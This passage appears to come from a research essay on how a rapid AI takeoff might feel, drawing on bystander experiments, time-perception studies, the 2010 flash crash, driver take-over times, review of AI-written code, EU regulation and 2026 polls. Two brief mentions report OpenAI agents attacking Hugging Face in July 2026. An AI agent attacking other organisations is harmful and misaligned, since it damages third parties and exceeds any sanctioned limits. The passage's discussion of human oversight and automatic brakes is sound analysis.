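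Of the participants who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. When three ordinary participants sat together, anyone reported it in only three of eight groups. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a person alone, at least one would have done so in about 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³). In a third version, two of the people in the room worked for the experimenters. According to Macmillan's social psychology textbook, they glanced up at the smoke and returned to their questionnaires. Only one in ten participants in this version reported the smoke.

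The presence of other people affected each step. In groups, the first person took about 20 seconds to notice the smoke, compared with 5 seconds for people alone, probably because people avoid looking around at strangers. That delay is far too short to explain why so many never reported the smoke. Those who stayed put had seen it but decided it was not a fire, and afterwards they explained it as something harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning.

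FORRT's *Bystander Effect* gives two explanations for why bystanders hold back: other people's passive behaviour and uncertainty inhibit them, and each person assumes someone else will act. In another experiment by Darley and Latané, participants heard someone apparently having a seizure. Everyone who thought they were the only listener tried to help, 85 percent of them before the seizure ended. Among those who believed four others were listening, only 31 percent had tried by then. The participants could not see one another, so calm faces can't explain the difference.

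Later research supports a weaker effect than these experiments suggest. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in a meta-analysis called *The bystander-effect*, confirmed that bystanders reduce helping on average but found a smaller reduction in dangerous emergencies. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020), in *Would I be helped?*, studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten. These findings do not overturn the 1968 result, since the conflicts were obvious and the smoke was ambiguous, but they suggest that clear danger prompts people to act even when others are present.

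### Whether AI has a fire alarm

Yudkowsky based an argument about AI on this experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). People in a group try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, so everyone sees calm faces and concludes there is no emergency. In his view, a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire, but people can still feel awkward acting on it. Yudkowsky argued that there would be no comparable signal before general AI arrived, and that people waiting for one were really waiting until it was socially acceptable to worry.

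The analogy is strongest for people who have noticed rapid progress but keep quiet because their colleagues do. An employee who thinks a new system could replace her department may say nothing in a meeting where everyone else talks about next year's budget. Her colleagues may think so too, but each person's silence reassures the others.

Latané and Darley's smoke experiment applies less well to the public debate about AI. Its participants had a few minutes with strangers, while people have had years to argue about AI openly. The experimenters' assistants were also acting, so their calm was no evidence about the smoke. Some people who are calm about AI have studied it and can give reasons, so it is sensible to consider their opinion. The experimenters also knew that the smoke was there and that reporting it was right. Nobody knows this much about a forecast of superintelligence, so failing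 to act on one isn't by itself the same mistake.

Participants also had an obvious response, which was to walk out and tell somebody, whereas a person who becomes convinced that AI is advancing dangerously fast may have no idea what to do next. Even people who agree about the danger may want different laws. O'Brien (2024) proposes that people's thresholds for seeing change depend partly on whether responding to it seems worthwhile. If he is right, having no useful response could also make people slower to accept that anything has changed.

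An alarm could show people that others also took the danger seriously, which would address the false calm seen in the smoke-filled room experiment, but it would not settle who should act. In the seizure experiment, listeners had little doubt that something was wrong, yet many still held back when they thought others could help. After a public warning about AI, companies, regulators and governments could likewise each expect another to act first, unless they had already agreed who would respond and how.

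## Studies of how long a period of rapid change feels

A public alarm would establish the date on which people agreed that something had changed, but they could still disagree about how long the surrounding months had felt. The insurance clerk in the imagined two-year transition remembered the second year, when his job changed four times and then disappeared, as longer than the previous five years. If asked midway through that year, he might have said that the weeks were passing quickly. Both answers could be sincere, because people judge time differently while it passes and when they look back on it.

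### Judging time as it passes and from memory

Block, Hancock and Zakay (2010), in *How cognitive load affects duration judgments*, combined 117 experiments, the earliest from 1906. Participants in some experiments knew from the start that they would have to say how long a task had lasted, while those in others were asked unexpectedly afterward. The researchers compared harder tasks, such as writing down a passage, with easier ones, such as just listening to it.

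According to a leading theory, people who expect to be asked how long something lasted judge its length with a mental clock whose pulses register only while they attend to time. Suppose the clock pulses once a second. Someone doing an easy task for a minute might register 54 pulses and judge that 54 seconds had passed. A difficult task leaves less attention for time, so someone doing one might register only 47 pulses and judge the minute to be shorter. These figures match the averages in the experiments that compared the two kinds of task, where people judged the time to be 90 percent of its actual length during easy tasks and 78 percent during difficult ones.

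People who don't expect to be asked how long a period lasted have no reason to keep track of time, so they have to estimate its length from memory. Block and colleagues favour the theory that a period seems longer the more changes people remember from it, such as interruptions or switches between kinds of activity.

The combined results support this distinction. A heavier mental load shortened duration judgements by 0.46 standard deviations among people who expected to be asked for them, and lengthened them by 0.26 among people who did not. The lengthening is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.49. It was large when interruptions or important events divided the period, and close to zero when little divided it. It appeared only for periods of a minute or longer.

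Cognitive load had no significant effect on the duration judgments of people who expected to be asked how long a period lasted but answered after a delay, probably because they too had begun to rely on memory. Someone who decided at the start of a takeoff to notice how long it lasted would therefore probably also end up judging it from memory.

Together, the two theories predict that an eventful period will pass quickly and then seem long in memory, and the reverse for an empty one. But the experiments lasted seconds or minutes, and over years people also forget much of what happened. Most surveys of ordinary life also measure how fast people felt time passed, not how long the period seems to have lasted.

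### Age and time pressure

Many people say that the years go faster as they get older. According to the memory theory, this happens because adults with settled routines have fewer new experiences to remember than children do. In a 2005 study, Marc Wittmann and Sandra Lehnhoff questioned 499 people aged 14 to 94 in Germany and Austria. Older people were more likely to say that the past ten years had gone quickly, but the differences were small.

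*The passage of time during the UK Covid-19 lockdown* (Ogden, 2020) reports that people who compare the present with earlier periods of their own lives say that time has sped up. When researchers compare age groups directly, the only consistent difference is in how fast the last ten years seem to have passed, while days and weeks seem to pass at much the same speed for old and young. A 70-year-old who says that years used to feel longer is relying on a memory of how time felt decades ago, which may be wrong.

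Steve Janssen, Makiko Naka and William Friedman proposed in 2013 that time pressure is part of the explanation, because people who felt short of time also tended to say it was passing quickly. If so, a takeoff that constantly gave people more to do than they could finish would seem fast to them at any age.

### Five months of crisis in Argentina

Few researchers have asked people how time seemed to pass during a political upheaval. In *Variación en la percepción del paso del tiempo*, Najmias (2007) translates one such study, by the sociologist Michael Flaherty and his colleagues Freidin and Sautu. Starting in December 2001, Argentina had five presidents in less than two weeks. The government froze most bank accounts, and by 2002 more than half the people of greater Buenos Aires were below the poverty line. In June 2002, students interviewed 198 people in the city, mostly at neighbourhood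 assemblies and protests, and asked them how the previous five months had passed.

Half of respondents said time had passed quickly and 26 percent said slowly. Another 19 percent could not choose, and 3.5 percent said it had passed at the same rate as clock time. Those who said quickly usually cited the number of events. One office worker said that processes which normally took fifteen years were happening in weeks. Those who said slowly talked about hunger, fear and waiting for a solution. A 66-year-old executive said time had gone quickly because one event followed another, and slowly because he had spent the whole summer queuing outside his bank.

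These answers support the prediction that an eventful period passes quickly, though suffering and waiting can make it feel slower. They give less evidence about how long the period seemed in memory, because the interviewers didn't ask about that. One journalist who found the months slow did say that December felt like ten years ago.

Flaherty explains the results differently from Block and colleagues. He thinks that distress makes people pay closer attention to themselves and their situation, so each hour contains more conscious experience and seems longer. Afterwards, in his view, people forget much of that experience, so almost any past period seems to have passed quickly. Under the memory theory, forgetting should also make a period seem shorter, but an eventful one should still seem longer than a dull one. The interviews do not show which explanation is right. None of the people who said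 the time had passed quickly mentioned forgetting, and many listed what they remembered. They were also activists whom the students met at political events, so they may have been busier than other Argentines.

### The pandemic as a natural experiment

The Covid-19 lockdowns changed daily life for whole countries within days, and psychologists surveyed people while it was happening. But lockdown was also monotonous. It removed journeys, celebrations and chance meetings, and many people repeated nearly the same day for weeks. Fernandez Velasco, Perroy and colleagues (2022) collected personal accounts in *Lost in pandemic time* and found themes including "impoverished time" and "suspended time". A technological takeoff might bring new events every week, so lockdown is only a partial guide to how it would feel.

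Ogden surveyed 604 people in the United Kingdom in April 2020. Of these, 41 percent said that day was passing faster than normal, and 40 percent said slower. For the week, 48 percent said faster and 39 percent said slower. Days seemed to pass faster for people with more demanding tasks and slower for those under more stress, much as in Argentina. Time also felt slower to older people and to people dissatisfied with their social contact. How much someone's routine had changed made no detectable difference, but most participants reported a large change, so there was little variation to study. Together, the factors Ogden measured explained only a small part of the differences between people.

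Results from other countries conflict. People in France and Italy mostly reported that time had slowed down, according to *Distortions to the passage of time during England's second national lockdown*, and Alatrany, Ogden and colleagues (2022) found the same in Iraq in *The passage of time in Iraq during the covid-19 pandemic*. But *Experiences of distortions to the passage of time during the Argentinian Covid* reports that time tended to feel faster in Argentina. The change could also last. In 2022, when France no longer had a lockdown or other health measures, 42 percent of French participants in *Experience and memory of time and emotions two years after the start* said that time was passing fast, compared with 69 percent for the period before the pandemic.

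The Blursday database covers more countries. Chaumon, Rioux and colleagues (2022), in *The Blursday Database as a Resource to Study Subjective Temporalities During Covid-19*, collected tests and questionnaires from 2,840 people in 12 countries. Participants rated how fast the past few days had passed on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged about 54 among those who felt most isolated and 68 among those who felt least isolated. The strictness of the official rules made no significant difference to the ratings.

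The Blursday researchers also asked participants, without warning, how long it had been since they last logged in to the study, which ranged from a minute to five hours. Estimates were about 30 percent shorter under the strictest rules than under the loosest. This fits the memory theory if people under strict rules had fewer changes to remember. But estimates were also shorter where people were moving around almost as much as normal, which does not fit. Both effects were very small, and the project has no measurements from before the pandemic.

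Other evidence contradicts the prediction that a monotonous period will seem short in memory. For *Experiencing a slow passage of time*, Fernandez Velasco, Perroy and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,306 people in France in mid-2021. Time had seemed slow to them, and the start of the pandemic felt longer ago than it was. Both impressions were stronger in people who felt a rift between their lives before and after the pandemic began. Such a break may make everything before it seem remote, even when little has happened since. If so, life before a takeoff might feel long ago even to people whose own days had since been dull.

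Lockdown may also have made it harder to remember when events happened. For *Lost time* (2023), Pawlak and Sahraie asked 277 UK residents in May 2022 to name the year of news events from 2017 to 2021, such as the blocking of the Suez Canal. The average error fell from 1.21 years for events of 2017 to 0.71 for those of 2020, as one would expect, but then rose to 1.15 for those of 2021. Pawlak and Sahraie suggest that people had too few birthdays, holidays and trips to use as landmarks. Depression, anxiety and stress weakly predicted the errors, but boredom did not.

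The missing landmarks are a plausible explanation, but the study did not test it. The study used only five events for each year, and those from 2021 may have been harder to date. The averages also don't show whether people placed the events too early or too late, so they can't show whether 2021 seemed long or short.

What an event is about may also affect how long ago it seems. *Evidence for content-dependent timing of real-life events during COVID-19 crisis* reports that, during the first lockdown, people dated pandemic-related events more accurately than unrelated ones, which seemed further in the past than they were. People who follow AI closely during a takeoff might similarly remember the order of its events but lose track of when other things in their lives happened.

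### A trader's three years

Unlike lockdown, a takeoff could be full of events. In an online discussion of what a two-year singularity would be like, one person predicted that most people would be bored for much of it, because nobody can stay excited for more than a couple of weeks. Another thought it might be constantly stressful, and quoted a cryptocurrency trader who had worked in a market that never closed. The trader often worked 18 hours a day, rarely slept for more than three hours at a stretch, and felt that he had lived "three days for every one that passed". His three years in that market seemed the longest of his life. That commenter expected a slow takeoff to feel similar.

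The trader's memory fits the prediction, since he had new problems every day and moved around the world. But it is one person's recollection, and he had chosen the work and could profit from reacting quickly. Few people would be in his position during a takeoff. A clerk who can only wait to hear whether he still has a job is more like the executive in the bank queue, and may feel the same months pass slowly.

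### Toffler and the limits of adaptation

In *Future Shock* (1970), the writer Alvin Toffler argued that "too much change in too short a time" leaves people stressed and disoriented. He thought that everyone has a limited capacity to adapt, and that even welcome changes use some of it up. He was more concerned with whether people can bear rapid change than with how long it seems to last.

Part of his evidence came from a scale that the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe published in 1967. It assigns points to 43 life events, including 100 for the death of a spouse, 50 for marriage, 47 for being fired and 29 for a change of responsibilities at work. A high total over a year or so is supposed to indicate a higher risk of illness. If each change at work counts separately, the clerk scores 163 for his second year. Someone who marries, has a baby, moves into a different line of work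 and achieves something outstanding scores 153, so by this measure their years are almost equally taxing.

The scale predicts illness only weakly. In 1970, Rahe and his colleagues compared the recent life changes of more than 2,500 US Navy sailors with their illnesses during a voyage. The correlation was about 0.12, so life changes accounted for roughly 1.4 percent of the variation in illness. In a 1976 review, Judith Rabkin and Elmer Struening found that correlations in such studies were usually below 0.3, which corresponds to less than 9 percent of the variation. These figures may still overstate the effect of change on health, because the scale counts illness itself and altered sleeping habits as life events.

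The scale treats good and bad changes alike, which is a more serious problem for Toffler. Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer reported in 1975 that distress was related to undesirable events but not to desirable ones. If change itself caused distress, desirable events should have been related to it too. The scale also adds up events over a long period without recording how close together they happened, so it hardly tests his claim about speed.

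The Argentine interviews come closer to the situation Toffler had in mind. Eight people called the period dizzying, and a 42-year-old housewife said that the government issued one measure after another and left no room to adjust. Her complaint is much like Toffler's, but those measures included the freeze on people's savings, so we cannot use her answer to separate the strain of rapid change from the harm the changes did.

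## Recorded response times of people and institutions

The Buenos Aires housewife who said that one measure after another left no room to adjust was comparing the time between events with the time she needed to respond to each. Researchers and regulators have recorded response times at many scales, from a driver pressing a brake pedal to a continent passing a law on AI. These records indicate how fast events can come before people lose the chance to act on them.

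### Seconds: taking over from an automated car

In the simplest laboratory tests, people press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on. Recognising a situation takes longer. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. The paper adds that in many activities nobody can notice such a cue and physically react in much less than a second.

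People are slower when they have been relying on a machine. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in simulators, in which drivers had to take back control from an automated car. The studies measured the time from the alarm or the hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. They had 4,556 participants and reported 520 average times, one for each group or condition. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at motorway speed travels about 80 metres. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

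Much of the spread in take-over times reflects how much time the drivers had. The slowest group took almost 20 seconds but had a 60-second countdown. In another study, people braked within 0.87 seconds of seeing a conspicuous red stop sign. Across all the studies, take-over times averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent.

Extra warning therefore helps less than it seems to. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with three seconds to act took over after 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with seven seconds took over after 3.04. Four more seconds of warning left them only about two more seconds to spare. If people respond to a slower takeoff the same way, they will start later and lose part of the extra time.

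Drivers who had already taken over control of the car once in an experiment were a second faster the next time, while those holding a phone or another device were 1.33 seconds slower. Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner with a sound or vibration than with a purely visual alarm, though few studies made that comparison.

The averages make drivers look safer than they are. In a later talk, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that some drivers took much longer than their group's average, and that the collisions come from these outliers. The analysis also measured only how soon drivers took over, not how well they then drove.

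### Minutes: the stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell almost 1,000 points and then quickly recovered. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the crash from trading records.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the regulators' timeline. At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager's program began selling E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the fund had set the program to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. For nine minutes, high-frequency traders, whose computers can trade within fractions of a second, bought what the program sold. Over the next three minutes, they sold aggressively.

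Their selling added to the trading volume, so the program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If traders then passed contracts among themselves until volume reached 30,000, it would sell 2,700, even though nobody new wanted to buy. The high-frequency traders did pass contracts back and forth for about a minute and a half, because too few longer-term investors were buying.

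At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buying interest then rose, prices steadied and the E-Mini began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, as prices rose.

The regulators credited the five-second pause with giving traders time to reassess and programs time to reset. The timing supports their explanation, though it is impossible to know from a single crash what would have happened without the pause. A person can notice a danger and press a key in five seconds, but needs far longer to find out why prices have fallen. The pause covered only the E-Mini. Buyers were disappearing from the market for individual shares at about the same time, and some shares lost almost their entire value.

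Investors watching the crash on a screen did not always see current prices. ForexLive (2010) reports that for more than five minutes from 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more. With a 20-second delay, the pause in the futures market would have ended before an investor's screen showed share prices from the moment the pause began.

Exchanges cancelled some of the trades later that day. The two agencies' staff published preliminary findings after twelve days, according to a statement by their chairs (SEC, 2010). The full findings came out on 30 September, 147 days after the crash (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). Explaining the slide took nearly 16,000 times as long as the thirteen and a half minutes between the start of the program's selling and the pause. If such a crash happened every week and each explanation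 took as long, investigators would have 21 inquiries open at once.

US regulators responded to the May 2010 flash crash before they had an explanation for it. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June the SEC approved a rule that stops trading in a share for five minutes, on every US exchange, if its price moves by 10 percent within five minutes. An institution can respond to an event before fully understanding it if it knows what kind of movement it wants to prevent.

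### Price spikes shorter than a reaction

An alert person could have intervened within thirteen minutes, but many smaller crashes are over before anyone can notice them. Johnson's team searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8 percent that took less than 1.5 seconds, with at least ten price changes in one direction and none in the other. They found 18,520, about a dozen per trading day. One crash and one spike they illustrate each lasted 25 milliseconds.

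They also found that the distribution of event sizes changed near the limit of human reaction time. The sizes of events lasting longer than a second followed a power law, in which each doubling of size makes an event rarer by the same factor. This pattern broke down once they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and upward spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds. The published version of the study, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013), describes this as an abrupt transition to an "all-machine phase", in which people can no longer intervene in real time.

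They attribute this to crowding, in which many programs use the same strategy and so trade the same way at once. In their model, each trader chooses a strategy by looking at the last m price movements, and there are 2^(m+1) possible strategies. A very fast program has time to use only a little history. If m is 3, there are 16 strategies, so 1,600 programs would average 100 per strategy, and each group would buy or sell together. If m is 12, there are 8,192 strategies, and most of the 1,600 programs would act separately. Price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders when they crowd together, but only with its square root when they act separately.

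Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, tested this reading on 5,529 such events from 2007 and 2008. They reasoned that machines reacting to one another would move the price in many small steps, whereas one large order, which a person could place, would move it in a single jump. One order moved the quoted price by at least 0.5 percent in 57 percent of the crashes and 60 percent of the spikes. In more than 40 percent of all the events, one order was enough to meet the 0.8 percent criterion.

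This does not show that people placed those orders, since programs can place large orders too. The data also recorded times only to the nearest second, so the test could not follow the events millisecond by millisecond. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the test with much finer data for 100 heavily traded shares in each of 2014 and 2021, and again found that single large jumps were common. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before the events, and the biggest jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading. They interpret this as traders cancelling their offers, briefly leaving so few that one order can move the price a long way. Guhr worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent check.

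The critics have weakened the claim that most of these events come from machines reacting to machines, but the events are still too fast for people to interrupt. Someone can start a spike by placing a large order, after which no one can intervene in the next 25 milliseconds. In about a quarter of the events that Braun and colleagues studied, the price had almost recovered after one more trade, so a person who looked at it a moment later might have seen nothing unusual.

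### Days: reviewing code that AI has written

Software companies have records of people trying to keep up with faster work over several months. A developer usually submits a change to a product as a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before the change is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at one software company whose technology chief had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

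| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Load per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 times as much |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests with a written comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, but because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number with a comment rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each wrote comments on slightly more pull requests than before. People therefore did roughly as much careful reading as before, and the additional code was either approved without comment or reviewed by a machine.

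The company could hardly have let the extra work wait, because the queue would have kept growing. A reviewer who receives twenty changes a week and can read only ten will have 100 unread after ten weeks. Delays did lengthen during 2025, until the slowest tenth of all changes took more than about 66 hours from the first edit to completion. That figure later fell, mainly because more changes bypassed careful review rather than because reviewers had caught up. Among changes that still received written comments from a person, the slowest tenth took about 73 hours or more in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

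He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. For example, developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes. But such measures can miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so the doubling may be close to the best that firms could have expected at the time.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from AI developers and finds that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a typical gap of 8 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that a growing volume of changes may push developers to use AI for reviewing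 as well.

Finding out what happened can also take days. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

### Years: the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. It could begin enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force a few days earlier, postponed duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

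By METR's long-run estimate, the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 196 days. At that rate, it would double nearly ten times between proposal and enforcement, enough to go from one-minute tasks to tasks of about 15 hours. If the trend continued, it would have doubled between 13 and 14 times from the proposal to August 2028.

These numbers overstate how slowly legislators reacted to chatbots. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. The Commission could start enforcing those rules three years and eight months, or almost seven doublings, after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Companies had to comply a year earlier, and part of the delay was meant to give them time to prepare.

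Governments can move much faster in an emergency. Italy confirmed its first locally acquired case of Covid-19 around 20 February 2020, closed off the first affected towns within days and announced a national lockdown on 9 March, 18 days after that case. Its government could use existing emergency powers and an old remedy, quarantine, so it did not need a new kind of law. The lockdown came about a hundred times faster than enforcement of the AI Act.

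The two are much closer when measured in doublings. If infections doubled every three days, as recorded cases in the United States did that March, 18 days allowed six doublings, or a 64-fold increase, so a response can be extraordinarily quick for a government and still be slow relative to the problem.

| Response | Recorded time | What was ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster recognises checkmate (Johnson and colleagues) | 0.65 seconds | Years of practice |
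| Driver takes over from an automated car (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.7 seconds on average | Driving skill, usually an alarm |
| Exchange pauses trading after heavy selling begins (FOW) | 13.5 minutes | An automatic trigger |
| Slowest tenth of code changes with written human review (He and colleagues) | 73 hours or more | A team of reviewers |
| Italy's national lockdown | 18 days | Emergency powers and quarantine |
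| Full official findings on the 2010 crash (CFTC) | 147 days | Investigators and trading records |
| AI Act, from proposal to enforcement on general-purpose models | 5.3 years | Only the usual procedure for making laws |

Preparation partly explains why a lockdown took weeks and a new law took years, but the slower responses also involved harder problems and required more people to agree.

### Alarms, reports and automatic brakes

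People who respond more slowly than an event unfolds experience it mainly through alarms, consequences and later reports. The very short price spikes are the clearest case. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* recounts that the data firm Nanex made them public in 2010, after the May crash had led it to examine trading records at a finer scale. The spikes had already been happening several times a day for years, but nobody had felt that the market was moving unusually fast at those moments, so people could judge their pace only from the records. Once the spikes were known, many traders stopped tracking them because they were so frequent.

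Something similar could happen in a takeoff. If AI systems settled thousands of disputes or contracts a second, the people affected might notice only that their bills had changed. Their sense of the pace of change would then depend on which records people kept and how soon anyone examined them.

An automatic brake can act during an event that people will understand only later. The 2010 pause did not require anyone to understand the crash, because the exchange had already decided which conditions would trigger it. Stopping a market for five seconds also does little harm, so a false alarm does not matter much. A company could limit an AI purchasing agent in the same way, by freezing its account whenever it spends more than a set amount in an hour. Such a brake is harder to design where no single number is enough to detect a problem, or where stopping is itself dangerous, as it would be for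 a car that switched itself off on a motorway.

The choice of trigger also determines which events a brake misses. The average price move in the events that Braun and colleagues studied was about 1.5 percent, and fewer than 2 percent of the events exceeded 5 percent. The rule that halts a share after a 10 percent move would therefore have missed nearly all of them. That may be sensible if they do little harm, but it means that many events nobody can stop may still occur in a market with working brakes.

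Slowing or stopping one part of a system may also leave the rest running. In 2010 the pause stopped trading in the E-Mini but did not switch off the program that was selling it. At the software company, a limit on how much code AI could write would have protected the reviewers but prevented the doubling that management wanted. He and colleagues instead recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep track of code that people no longer read.

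How long a pause needs to last depends on who has to act next. Five seconds is enough for a trading program to reset, and five minutes may be enough for a trader to check whether a price is an error. Regulators took twelve days to produce their preliminary account of the 2010 crash. A pause meant to give a parliament time to write a law would have to last months or years.

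## Surveys on the pace of AI

Whether a parliament gets a pause of months or years depends partly on whether voters want one. Pollsters have asked Americans about the speed of AI since 2023. Their polls contain three different questions: whether AI is moving too fast, whether it is moving faster than the respondent expected, and whether somebody should slow it down. News reports often treat the answers to all three as signs of how fast AI seems to people.

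People can answer these questions in any combination. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque says that AI progresses fast on its own, like anything once it gets going, but that the speed doesn't really bother her. Another person might have predicted the current pace exactly and dreaded it. A third might think AI is moving too fast but oppose a slowdown because other countries would continue developing it. Only the question about expectations comes close to measuring how fast AI seems. People who answer "too fast" are judging the pace, and they may be judging it by what workers, schools or governments can cope with.

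### American polls in 2026

Fox News (2026) polled registered voters in January. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) give results for all adults from February and March. YouGov asked about pace twice within a month for *The Economist*. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late September poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago.

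| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Use of AI in the US | Too fast about 60%, right pace about 30%, too slow 6% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | US adults | How AI is advancing | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | 1,397 US adults | Pace compared with what the respondent expected | Faster 51%, about as fast 38%, not as fast 8%, no answer 4% |
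| YouGov | 9–11 May | US adults | How AI is advancing | Too fast 71%, too slow 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | US adults | How AI is advancing, in slightly different words | Too quickly 65%, about right 22%, too slowly 1% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults | How AI technology in the US is developing | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

The share who said "too fast" rose from 60 percent in January to 71 percent in May, then fell to 64 percent in September. The polls differed too much to show that Americans became less concerned about the pace of AI over the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Fox surveyed only registered voters and asked about the use of AI, which can spread quickly even when the technology isn't advancing. YouGov's two questions differed in wording. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another September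 poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast, 14 points below the AP-NORC figure for adults that month.

The comparison between the two polls also depends on how undecided people are counted. Pew recorded 16 percent as not sure, while the three AP-NORC answers leave only about 1 percent unaccounted for. Among people who chose one of the three speeds, 75 percent in the Pew poll (63 out of 84) said "too quickly", against 65 percent in the AP-NORC poll. That is a fall of ten points between February and September, whereas the published share rose by one point. Neither comparison is reliable, because the people who told Pew they were unsure might have picked "about right" if they had felt obliged to choose.

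Measuring a trend requires asking similar people the same question more than once. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest, with two surveys that share 1,241 respondents, though it asked about regulation instead of pace. Between February–March and June–July, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 percent, a change that chance could explain (95 percent confidence interval for the difference: −2.1 to 7.2 points). Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose much more over the same months, by 12 points, which is well beyond what chance could explain.

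### Faster than expected

Quinnipiac found a much narrower majority than the polls on "too fast" did. A month earlier, Pew had found 63 percent saying "too quickly". If both polls describe the same public, at least 12 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly but no faster than they had expected. Sampling error in the two polls could shift that minimum by several points.

The 51 percent figure is an uncertain measure of surprise because it relies on people remembering what they used to expect. Hindsight bias would lead some of them to believe they had seen the present pace coming, so the true share who were surprised may be higher. Others may never have had an expectation until the interviewer asked about one. Exponential growth bias would leave many people surprised by rapid progress, but nobody recorded these respondents' earlier forecasts, so their answers can't show whether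 it did. A survey could test this by asking people what they expect AI to do in two years, then interviewing the same people again when the two years are up.

Judgements of pace also seem to depend little on how much AI has changed a person's own life. In the Fox poll, 53 percent of voters said AI had not made much difference to them and about 60 percent said its use was spreading too fast, so at least 13 percent must have said both. Quinnipiac asked about AI's effect on daily life in April 2025 and again in March 2026. The level of impact people reported hardly changed, but the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent.

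### Conflicting results by age and party

In the AP-NORC poll, young people were more worried than old people about the pace of AI. Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that 70 percent of people under 30 and 60 percent of those aged 60 and over think AI "should be slowed". The poll question was about whether AI is developing too fast, so her article conflates two of the three questions.

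Fox found the reverse in January, when voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say "too fast". A YouGov poll around the start of June leaned the same way, with 28 percent of adults under 45 saying the pace was about right, compared with 18 percent of older adults. But majorities of every age group said it was too fast.

Several differences between the polls could account for this:

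- **Subject.** Voters under 30 told Fox that AI had helped them more often than harmed them, by 45 to 28 percent. A question about using AI may remind them of a tool they like, while a question about its development may bring to mind their career prospects.
- **Age groups.** YouGov combines people in their twenties with people in their thirties and early forties, who may think differently. In Annenberg's summer survey, 11 percent of those under 30 expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, against 21 percent of those aged 30 to 49.
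- **Sample size.** A poll of 1,005 voters may include only about 150 people under 30, which would give that group a margin of error of 8 points or more.

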